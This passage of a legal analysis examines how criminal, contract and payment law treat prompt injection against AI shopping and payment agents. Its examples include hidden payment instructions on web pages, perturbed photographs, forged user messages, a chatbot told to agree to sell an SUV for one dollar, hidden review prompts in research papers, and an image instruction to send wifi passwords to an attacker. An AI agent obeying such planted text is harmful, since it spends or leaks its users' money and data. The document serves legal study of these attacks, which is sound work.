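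A prosecutor can reply that the clerk does not have to be fooled. The BGH, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, asks whether the conduct would have the *character* of a deception if aimed at a person. It wrote in December 2025 that a message's meaning depends largely on how its recipient would understand it and what the parties expect. A clumsy forgery of the user's message is still an attempt to deceive, even if a careful assistant would spot it. This reply works for forged authority but not for a bare order, which contains no false claim for the assistant to accept or reject.

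The court could instead imagine a more gullible assistant. In its 2001 decision, it imagined a bank clerk who checked only what the computer checked, and a court today might likewise give the assistant a language model's weaknesses. But an assistant who obeys any sentence written in the right style would be no different from the agent. Anything that works on the agent would also deceive the assistant, so the test would exclude nothing.

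German prosecutors might do better to avoid the comparison with a human clerk by charging the variant of computer fraud that covers incorrect program design. In the gaming machine case of 2016, the BGH held that a person designs a program even if they only lay new steps over the existing ones. A planted instruction arguably does this, since it adds a payment to the steps the agent was going to take, and nobody entitled to set those steps wanted that payment. A defendant could object that they left the agent's software unchanged and only supplied text for it to read. Changing software and supplying text are hard to tell apart with a language model, but a court that must keep criminal offences within definite limits may hesitate to call a sentence on a web page a program.

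Recent German decisions do not suggest that judges will stretch the law to cover planted instructions. In another case in January 2026, the BGH followed its ruling on the contactless-card robber, as the online journal HRRS reports. In 2024 the higher regional court in Braunschweig held that transferring someone else's cryptocurrency without permission is not an offence. Nadeborn and Raedecke (2025), in *Strafbarkeitslücke beim Kryptodiebstahl*, agree that neither computer fraud nor the forgery offences cover the transfer. If judges accept that gap, they may also accept one for planted instructions.

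The defence might also compare a household that lets its agent pay without confirmation to the bank that waived the PIN. That comparison is weak because the bank had shown that it did not much care who used the card for small payments, whereas the household named the seller it wanted to pay.

### The altered photograph

The altered photograph is the closest modern equivalent of the metal disc in *R v Hands*. Neither contains a statement, and both work because a machine cannot tell one thing from another. A human viewer would see an accurate picture of an oven that may really be for sale.

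Some attacks that use pictures are planted instructions rather than perturbations, so the arguments about orders apply to them. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an image contained a hidden written instruction for an agent to send the computer's saved wifi passwords to the attacker. Those arguments don't apply to perturbations, which contain no words to interpret.

The English fraud offence and deceit therefore probably do not apply. Wire fraud also looks doubtful. Michael Smith's bots implied that somebody was listening to the songs, but it is hard to identify anything false that the altered pixels would lead anyone to believe. Japanese prosecutors would struggle to call the pixels false information, but they might argue that the thief used the agent to send the bank a wrongful command. The New South Wales definition of deception would fit best, because it requires only conduct that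 causes a machine to make an unauthorised response.

In Germany, the clerk would see only an oven. The prosecution's best precedent is the 1994 slot machine case, in which the BGH applied the catch-all variant based on what the machine's operator would have allowed. The household would certainly not allow anyone to steer its agent with doctored pixels. But that reasoning depends on the owner's will, which the BGH has since rejected as the test for unauthorised use of data. Austria's offence, as JUSLINE prints it, avoids this problem because it does not require the input to be unauthorised.

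Theft describes the wrong better. The household agreed to pay for an oven, not to give money to whoever could trigger the payment, and in *Kennison* the High Court of Australia rejected a similar argument that the owner had consented. German theft law, however, does not cover a bank balance. English law treats a balance as a debt that the bank owes its customer, and a person can steal it by having the bank reduce it. But in *R v Briggs* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that a person who tricks owners into making a transfer has not "appropriated" the money, because the word suggests something more direct than triggering a payment. A prosecutor could answer that the owners in *Briggs* were deceived but did decide to pay, whereas nobody decided to make the payment that the photograph triggered, so the thief is more like someone who enters the transfer personally.

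Offences of interfering with data fit less well in most places, because the thief changed only their own photograph and damaged neither the model nor the bank's records. The BGH left open the possibility of charging the contactless-card robber with suppressing or altering data, but mainly because he had taken the card itself. Nadeborn and Raedecke rule that offence out for cryptocurrency transfers. The English offence of impairing a computer is the exception because temporary impairment is enough, so prosecutors there could charge it alongside theft. In Germany, the thief with the photograph has a realistic chance of acquittal.

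### An attacker who does not know who will read the text

A thief who plants text on a public page doesn't know whether an agent will ever read it or whose money the agent might spend, but this uncertainty rarely prevents proof of intent. In English law, a person intends a result they are trying to bring about, however unlikely it is, so someone who posts a payment link for agents to use intends to gain from it. Wire fraud does not require a particular victim either.

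The English offence also requires the defendant to know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and this mental element could cause more trouble. A thief who forges a message from the user obviously knows it is untrue, but one who posts a bare order can say, perhaps truthfully, that they never thought of it as a statement about anything.

In Germany the uncertainty affects when the crime begins. Computer fraud requires a loss, but attempts are also punishable because the statute applies the rules of ordinary fraud (Hochschule Mittweida's *Computerbetrug nach § 263a* reprints the text). In 1997 the BGH considered a pharmacist who had left out a poisoned bottle for burglars who might return. It held that if the person setting a trap thinks it merely possible that a victim will come, the attempt begins only when the victim appears and is about to walk into the trap. On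 that reasoning, a hidden order on an obscure page becomes an attempt only when an agent opens the page.

A person can admit planting the text and still deny a bad purpose, as Elliott did. He said he had been auditing the court to find out whether anyone read his filings. He told Koebler that the instruction could do no harm, because if the court used no AI, nobody would notice it, and if the court did use AI, the audit would reveal that. The court did not use AI to review filings. Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and rejected Elliott's explanation, partly because he kept hiding messages after the court warned him.

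Researchers have offered the same excuse for hiding instructions in their papers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 research papers posted online, from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some of the instructions told AI systems to give only positive reviews. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the practice as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI. But the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning called hiding text to seek a favourable review misconduct, even though their reviewers were not supposed to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe to someone who is not allowed to take one. Hiding such text would seldom be criminal fraud, because a place at a conference is not money or property.

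The same organisers accepted hidden text that only detects whether a reviewer has used AI. They later hid such instructions themselves in papers for their 2026 conference, to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They rejected hundreds of submissions connected with the reviewers they caught.

That practice is hard to reconcile with the Brazilian view of intent. The court in Bahia held that the command's invisibility proved it was fraudulent, and a technical note by CIJMG (2026), a body within the courts of Minas Gerais, calls the technique inherently intentional and a form of procedural fraud. Invisible text shows that its author wanted a machine to read something that people would miss, but it doesn't show why. To determine that, a court has to look at the instruction itself, and the order for $5,000 is hard to explain innocently. A person who only wants to know whether agents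 obey hidden text can ask them to write a harmless word, and does not need a working payment link.

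## Is the owner bound by a bargain that a tricked system made?

Convicting someone of planting text would not by itself undo a purchase that the text caused. That depends on contract law, which normally binds two parties who appear to have agreed, whatever either was thinking. A household whose agent ordered an overpriced oven therefore needs a legal ground for getting out of the contract, as does a car dealer whose chatbot accepted an absurd price.

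### Whose act is it?

The law on automated contracts treats software as a tool and its output as the act of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a machine, not an agent in the legal sense. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The comments assume software that stays within preset rules, but they leave courts free to adapt the definition if programs become able to learn from experience.

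Under the Act, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from an automated shop can cancel if the shop gave them no chance to correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, return or destroy the goods as it reasonably asks, and not have benefited from them. The Act gives no such right when software makes the error, so a household whose agent orders the wrong thing, or a dealer whose chatbot quotes the wrong price, usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

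The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers software that can respond differently to the same input. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another method of attribution (UNCITRAL, 2025). An unexpected result alone does not change this. But article 7 settles only whose action it was, and other rules decide whether that person must bear the consequences.

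One of those rules is article 8, which countries may leave out. It stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The guide says that this covers interference by third parties as well as programming errors. The drafters made the article optional because they thought existing law could already handle such cases and feared that a special rule might disrupt it.

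### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading judgment on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

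That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software normally based its prices on other orders in the market. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for the software to use if those orders ran out. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

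Quoine argued that the customers had made a unilateral mistake, a mistake by one side. At common law in Singapore, such a mistake makes a contract void if the mistake concerns a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew about it or deliberately ignored the obvious. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, lets a court set the contract aside if the other side didn't know about the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. English courts doubt that they have this equitable power.

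The court rejected Quoine's argument by four to one. The majority held that the customers had made no mistake about the price, because the orders placed for them were to buy at the best available price and were filled at that price. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, and that was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract, not its terms.

The majority also considered what B2C2 had known. Nobody there learned of the trades until they were over, so nobody could have noticed a mistake at the time. The majority therefore examined the knowledge and intentions of Boonen, who had written the software, since otherwise anyone could escape the rule on mistake by trading through software. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so Boonen's reasons for writing it explained what it did. The majority asked whether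 he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. The judges accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2, and had not expected anyone to accept the price.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought this test let traders keep windfalls they would recognise as errors on sight. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He thought the court should undo the trades if something had obviously gone badly wrong and undoing them would harm nobody who had since relied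 on them.

The majority found it artificial to imagine a human reviewing the trades, because the parties had chosen to trade automatically and had not reserved any right to review the results. That reasoning is persuasive for professional traders on an exchange whose terms make trades irreversible, but less so for a household that uses a shopping agent to save time and has probably never thought about what it would do if the agent failed.

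### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority's test requires a person who decided what the software would do, but nobody at a language model's developer decides what the model should pay for a particular oven. The trial judge had said that the law would have to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

A court could look instead at what the deployer knew. The deployer's instructions, test results and customer complaints would be evidence, as would a decision to keep the system running after learning that it overcharged people. The majority's approach already allows this, because it includes the knowledge of whoever runs the software. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a similar rule, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could show its user's state of mind, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

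A court might also look to the system's own records for evidence of what the owner knew. An AI sales agent might record that a buyer's offer looks like a typing error and then accept it anyway. Courts often treat what an employee knows as known to the employer. They could do the same here, but they would then be treating software as able to know things while calling it a tool.

Mance's test and article 8 avoid the problem because they depend on what a reasonable person would have realised. That standard is probably the best replacement, since a judge can apply it without working out why a model behaved as it did. In many cases of trickery, though, the court will not need a replacement. It has to decide what the party trying to enforce the bargain knew, and someone who planted an instruction knows what they were trying to make the system do.

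### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris Bakke told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. Bakke then asked for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for at most one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not hand over a car, and the incident does not appear to have reached a court.

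The chatbot's words count as the dealer's, but that does not make them an offer. Courts ask how a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood them, and this customer had supplied the words "legally binding" himself. A chat window that answers questions about cars also does not look like a place where a dealer completes sales.

If there was a contract, mistake is the dealer's best defence. The price is a term, and Bakke must have known that the dealer did not mean to sell a Tahoe for a dollar. He could cite *Quoine* to argue that the chatbot also worked as built, but the orders in *Quoine* were set up to accept the best available price, whatever it was, while only Bakke told this chatbot to accept any price. American law is also more generous to the mistaken party than Singapore's common law. It is generally enough that the other side had reason to know of the mistake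 or was at fault in causing it, as long as the mistaken party had not taken on the risk.

The law of misrepresentation fits this case badly. A person can usually cancel a contract if the other side's false statement persuaded them to make it, but Bakke's instruction to agree with everything stated no fact. The dealer would have had a much better case if Bakke had posed as its manager.

The dealer could also argue that the chatbot lacked authority. A human salesperson who sold an SUV for a dollar would exceed their authority, and a customer who knew this could not hold the dealer to the sale. The same rule may not apply to software. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that current AI agents cannot form a genuine one. A court could still apply the rule by analogy, asking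 what authority the dealer appeared to have given its chatbot.

Article 8 would probably protect the dealer, but its first condition could become harder to meet. A customer might argue that any business in 2026 should expect people to talk chatbots into things, so the dealer could reasonably have expected this sale. The dealer could answer that knowing about a general risk is different from expecting this particular result, as the owner of a deceived system could in a deceit claim. That answer would be weaker if the dealer had already seen its chatbot agree to several one-dollar sales and left it running.

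Smaller discounts are harder to judge. Suppose a customer uses the same trick to get 10% off. The customer still knows that the dealer did not intend the discount, but the dealer may be unable to prove that the customer knew, because dealers do give 10% off. Customers must also remain free to bargain, for example by pointing to a competitor's real price. Doing so uses the chatbot as the dealer intended, unlike telling it to ignore the dealer's instructions.

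### A customer who tricked nobody

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline had to pay for what its chatbot said. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund.

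The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that should have cost 979.48, and recovered the difference of 650.88.

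The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt reasonably relied. It did not rule that the chatbot had made a contract. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on private law, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The result is still easy to defend, because Moffatt asked an honest question and got a believable answer. If Moffatt had told the chatbot to promise a refund, relying on the promise would not have been reasonable, and the claim would have failed for much the same reason that Bakke could not have claimed a car.

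### A seller who manipulates the buyer's agent

Now suppose the household's agent buys a real oven for $2,400 when other shops sell it for $900. The seller's page contained hidden instructions for shopping agents to choose this oven without comparing prices. The household gets what it ordered, at a price within its $5,000 limit.

Mistake is a weaker argument here than it was for the car dealer. The page showed the price and the agent accepted it, so there was no mistake about a term. The household only assumed that its agent had looked for a good deal. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer refused to complete a purchase of oats because they were new, not old. The judges said that a buyer's false belief about the goods does not release the buyer, even if the seller knows of it and says nothing, unless the seller is guilty of fraud or deceit. American law can also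 take account of mistakes about basic assumptions behind a contract, but it does not usually treat the market price as such an assumption.

If the hidden text falsely stated that every other shop had sold out, the household could try to cancel the purchase for misrepresentation. The reasoning in *Renault* about reliance through a computer should support that claim. The household could not make the same argument if the text only gave an instruction not to compare prices.

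The owner's best argument may come from the law on disloyal human agents. In English law, a buyer can usually cancel a purchase if the seller secretly paid the buyer's agent to arrange it, even if nobody lied about the goods or the price. Hidden text has a similar effect, because it makes the AI agent serve the seller while the owner thinks it is working for them. The argument depends on a court accepting this comparison, even though software cannot be bribed and may not be an agent in law. The seller would have little ground to object, since it knew the agent was supposed to act for the owner.

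Article 8 leads to the same result without the comparison. The household could not reasonably have expected its agent to skip the price check it had requested. The seller knew this because it had written the instruction to skip the check, so it could not rely on the order. Other law would determine how the household gets its money back. Consumers in the European Union and the UK may not need these arguments, because they can normally return goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason.

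### When a stranger planted the text

The other party's innocence can change the result. Suppose that a stranger posted the hidden text in a customer review, and the seller knew nothing about it. The majority in *Quoine* considered a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because of somebody else's lie, and saw no reason why the lie should undo the contract if the seller neither knew of it nor took part in it. Article 8 leads to the same result unless the seller should have known that the household did not expect the order. The contract for the expensive oven would stand, and the household could sue the stranger if it could find them.

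The household could argue that a stranger who took over its agent placed the order, just as a thief who orders goods with a stolen password does so in place of the account holder. It could point to article 7, which attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", since only the stranger had the purpose of buying this oven. But the guide deals with third-party interference under article 8, which applies only after a court has attributed the action to one of the parties. The stolen password is also a poor comparison, because the household itself sent the agent to read the page and gave it the power to buy.

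Holding the owner to the bargain seems fair when the price is merely high. An honest seller cannot tell a manipulated order from a careless one, and if owners could challenge every such order, sellers would have to treat all automated sales as provisional. The case is different if the order is obviously wrong, for example if a stranger's injected text makes the agent buy five identical ovens for one household. A human shop assistant would probably call to check. If the shop's software processed the order, the majority in *Quoine* would ask whether anyone who wrote or ran that software had foreseen such mistakes and meant to profit from them, and the answer would almost certainly be no.

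Mance's approach would allow the household to cancel. He gave the example of a hacker who cuts an exchange off from its price data, and said the law must be able to correct such errors even when no user of the exchange was at fault. A shop that learns of the mistake before the ovens leave the warehouse loses little if the order is cancelled. Once it has delivered and installed them, or ordered them specially, the argument for making it share the household's loss is much weaker.

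## Who bears the loss when a manipulated agent pays a thief?

A household that has lost $5,000 to a stranger will probably call its bank before a lawyer. Banks refund many stolen payments even if nobody finds the thief, but most of the refund rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. Authorisation here means consent to a payment, whereas in hacking law it means permission to use a computer.

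Consent is hard to judge when an agent has been manipulated, because the household authorised the agent but not this payment. The bank can argue that consent is a matter of procedure, so the household consented to any payment the agent made by using the login or card as arranged. The household can answer that consent must cover the payment itself, including who receives it. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects European disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing.

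Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a fraudulent merchant because of manipulated online content. It argues that the main question is whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority. It adds that few users will trust agents if they bear the risk of every payment the system technically permits, but the service may cost too much to run if providers pay for every unexpected outcome.

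The table shows what the customer would lose under each set of rules if it reported the payment at once and was not grossly negligent.

| Payment | If unauthorised | If authorised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US debit card or electronic transfer | At most $50 | $5,000 |
| US credit card | At most $50 | $5,000, or nothing if the customer can dispute undelivered goods |
| US business transfer | Nothing, or $5,000 if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure | $5,000 |
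| UK bank transfer | At most £35 | At most £100 if the reimbursement scheme applies, otherwise $5,000 |
| EU bank transfer | At most €50 | $5,000, unless the bank mishandled the name check or (under the new rules) the thief posed as the bank |

### American bank accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers who pay by debit card or electronic transfer. A transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days owes at most $50. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500, and a consumer who does not report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of receiving a bank statement that shows it can lose more.

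The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official comment gives the example of a family member (an older version is reprinted in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*). If someone lends a relative a card to withdraw $20 and the relative takes $200, the cardholder bears the loss.

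*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to software. It calls the question of whether the customer or the bank bears the loss "largely settled", because a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is normally responsible for what the third party does with them. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, even though its member banks would benefit from that answer. It says the existing consumer rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents.

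The association is right to be cautious. The exclusion concerns a "person", which Lexaris's copy of the regulation defines as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank therefore has to argue that the household initiated the payment itself, using the agent as a tool, or that the household gave access to the company that runs the agent. If either argument succeeds, the household loses the full $5,000. The household will reply that the thief initiated the payment through the agent, and that nobody gave the thief access to anything. If that is right, the bank bears the loss, except perhaps for the first $50. The household could dispute even the $50, since no card or code was lost or stolen.

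The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, explain that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing account details has not "furnished" them, so the fraudster's transfers are unauthorised. This helps the household only by analogy, because nobody tricked the household into giving its agent access, and the thief never learned the account details. But the guidance shows that someone who gains the use of an account by fraud does not inherit the customer's permission.

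The household's argument is stronger if the thief used a planted instruction or an altered photograph, because the thief caused a payment that nobody in the household had asked for. With the false notice, the household had already asked its agent to pay the seller, and the thief changed only where the money went. The argument fails if the agent asked for confirmation and someone tapped "yes", because the consumer then initiated the transfer.

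A bill in Congress, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would change both results. As Alston & Bird (2024) summarised it, the bill would cover transfers that consumers make because of fraud. It would also limit the exclusion to a "natural person" with access to the account, so a bank could no longer rely on the exclusion when the household gave a company access.

### Credit cards and business transfers

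American credit card rules cap the customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but they define authorised use broadly. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a Goodwin briefing on Mondaq, explains that a payment is authorised if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Apparent authority depends on what the customer led others to believe, and a household that registers its card with a shopping agent has given the impression that the agent may use it.

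But the household does not have to win that argument, because it can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrive, even if it authorised the purchase. A thief who takes a card payment while posing as an appliance shop will not deliver an oven, so the household should get its $5,000 back. The household's loss may therefore depend less on how the thief manipulated the agent than on whether the agent paid by credit card or bank transfer.

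Businesses have less protection. Most of their bank transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A firm and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code that must accompany each order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is normally bound by the order even if nobody at the firm authorised it. The firm can avoid being bound if it proves that the person responsible was neither an insider nor someone who gained access to its payment systems or security information. A thief who works through the firm's own AI agent has arguably gained that access.

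A firm whose agent sends $5,000 to a thief will therefore usually bear the loss. Its best argument is that the bank skipped a step in the security procedure or that the procedure was unreasonable. A code that an agent can supply alone is poor evidence that any human wanted the payment, so a bank that knows its customers use agents may have to offer a better procedure.

### The United Kingdom's two refund systems

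Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though in some cases it can deduct up to £35. It can refuse if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and customers whose gross negligence caused the loss may have to bear it. If the customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that they did.

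For a long time, people who had been tricked into making a transfer themselves had no such right. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty to question clear instructions from a customer whom fraudsters had persuaded to send £700,000 abroad. The court added that when an agent gives the instruction, a bank with reason to suspect that the agent lacks authority must check with the customer. The judges had human agents in mind, but a bank that sees an obviously strange order from an AI agent might face the same argument.

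Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into authorising a transfer. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* sets out the main terms. Banks must pay within five working days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Our household loses at most £100 if the scheme covers it, and each bank pays a little under $2,500.

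Whether it does is uncertain. The definition in The Payments Association's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 2* (2024), a set of slides from the Payment Systems Regulator, requires that someone "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money and that the consumer authorise the payment. The thief in our example manipulated only an agent. The bank could therefore refuse a refund for an unauthorised payment by saying that the household had authorised it through its agent. It could then refuse reimbursement for a scam by saying that nobody had deceived the household.

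If the agent's payment counts as the household's own act, it is hard to see why the deception of the agent should not count as deception of the household, so the bank should not win both arguments. The High Court accepted a similar idea in *Renault*, when it held that a claimant can rely on a lie through a computer. The Act behind the scheme is also broader than the scheme's definition. It refers to a payment order "executed subsequent to fraud or dishonesty", words that the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) repeated when it extended reimbursement to another payment system. These words do not mention a deceived consumer, so the regulator could probably cover manipulated agents without new legislation.

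If the agent displays the thief's account number and someone in the household taps "yes", the household easily fits the definition, because the thief has deceived a consumer who then authorised the payment. In the United States, the same tap would defeat a claim under Regulation E. Asking for confirmation could therefore make a refund more likely in the United Kingdom but less likely in the United States.

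Firms reimburse 97% of claims within the scheme's scope but only 65% of all claims, according to an independent review reported in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The scheme covers transfers between UK accounts, but not card payments or money sent abroad. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026 and decide by May 2027, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). The planned topics include investment scams and how careful consumers must be, but not AI agents.

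### The European Union's current rules and their replacement

Under the EU's current directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented in the form agreed with the bank, as the law firm Ashurst explains. On 15 October 2026 the EU's Court of Justice decided what happens when a bank blames the customer for an unauthorised payment. A woman in Poland had entered her login details on a fake bank website, and a thief used them to transfer about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

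According to *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, the bank had to refund her immediately and could try to recover the money from her afterwards. A bank can delay a refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. A bank that thinks a household was reckless to let an agent pay must therefore refund the $5,000 first and prove gross negligence later. But the refund rule applies only if the payment was unauthorised.

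A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so customers could not rely on it before autumn 2028.

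Article 49(1a) of the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) could help a household whose agent was manipulated. Under it, a payment is not authorised if a third party acting without the customer's consent "initiated or modified" it. The household can argue that a thief who posts a false notice modifies the household's payment to the seller, and that a thief who plants an instruction to pay initiates a new payment. The bank can answer that the thief never touched a payment order, because the agent wrote the order and put the thief's account in it from the start.

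The introductory notes do not resolve this. According to the notes, fraud has blurred the line between authorised and unauthorised payments, and courts should consider the conditions in which a customer consented. But they also state that a customer may have authorised a payment on "manipulated premises", and that refunding every fraud would be too expensive and make customers less careful.

If a court decides that the household authorised the payment, the new right to a refund for deceived consumers will seldom help. It applies only when someone manipulates a consumer by posing as the consumer's own bank, through channels that appear to belong to that bank. It does not apply when a thief poses as an appliance seller. Even if a page imitated the bank, the household would face the same difficulty as in the UK, because the thief would have manipulated its agent rather than the consumer.

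A check on the payee's name may help more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer in euros. An agent that believes the false notice will enter the seller's name with the thief's account number, and the bank should report a mismatch. If the bank does not run the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the full amount. If the bank gives the warning and the agent pays anyway, the household will struggle to hold the bank liable. The check does not help if a planted instruction gives the agent the thief's real name, because the name will then match the account.

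Under the new regulation, the bank also bears more of the risk when a payment is made without the usual identification. Banks normally have to identify customers by two independent means, such as a password and a phone. Freshfields (2026) notes that this requirement creates difficulties for AI agents. If the bank fails to require this identification, or if either it or the payee's bank uses an exemption, an honest customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment. The German court that acquitted the contactless-card robber of computer fraud reasoned similarly that a bank that waives the PIN accepts the risk.

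The company behind the agent may also have to pay. EU law regulates "payment initiation" services, which start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. Ashurst asks whether providers of AI agents will need a licence to offer them. If the provider offers such a service and is liable for the unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the household and then recovers the $5,000 from the provider. The provider has to prove that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authorised and free of faults. The regulation also forbids these services to change a transaction's amount or payee, and an agent changes the payee if it replaces the seller's account with the thief's.

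The regulation is less favourable to customers than the October judgment in one respect. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence will have up to 15 business days to investigate before deciding whether to refund the customer. It must invite the customer to explain what happened and cannot treat silence as proof of negligence.

### What a signed mandate would prove

Payment companies are trying to reduce these disputes by recording what the customer allowed the agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard published in September 2025, calls this record a mandate. In the original version, a user who is present at the purchase signs the exact basket, including the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs a description of what it may buy and under what conditions. The signature is cryptographic, so anyone can check that a particular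 key was used to sign the mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

How much this helps the household depends on what it signed. If the mandate names the seller, a payment to anyone else contradicts the mandate, and the household has good evidence that it did not consent. If the mandate allows any kitchen appliances up to $5,000, a thief posing as an appliance shop can stay within its terms, and the bank will rely on the signature. If the agent builds a basket from the thief's page and the household signs it, the mandate proves that the household agreed to that purchase, but not that the household was told the truth about it.

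A valid signature also does not show whether someone manipulated the agent. To find that out, an investigator would need a record of the pages the agent read. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that AP2's records can show what information each participant received, but do not help a customer whose agent bought something the customer had not approved. Such records are evidence, but someone must still decide who pays. The new EU regulation limits their weight, because proof that the bank authenticated a payment is not necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised it.

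Visa's and Mastercard's programmes for agents replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the card network can link to a particular agent. This lets the bank that issued the card see that an agent is paying. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 impose new duties on agent platforms but contain no separate dispute rules for agents. A Visa customer therefore has to dispute a payment on the ordinary grounds, such as fraud or undelivered goods. The token could make fraud harder to establish, because it shows that the customer registered the agent, but it does not affect a complaint that the oven never came.

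### Regulators' plans and the first attempts at theft

*Modernising payment services regulation*, a UK government consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, acknowledges that the current rules predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use in payments. It asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026) reports that in November the FCA also updated its guidance for companies whose agents may be providing regulated financial services without permission. That could matter to a household claiming a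 refund, because the refund rules apply to payment firms and a software company may not be one.

On 11 November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with an article on consumer contracts that AI agents make. According to Chargeflow, it would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control their agents, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties might prevent some losses, but they would not determine who refunds the $5,000.

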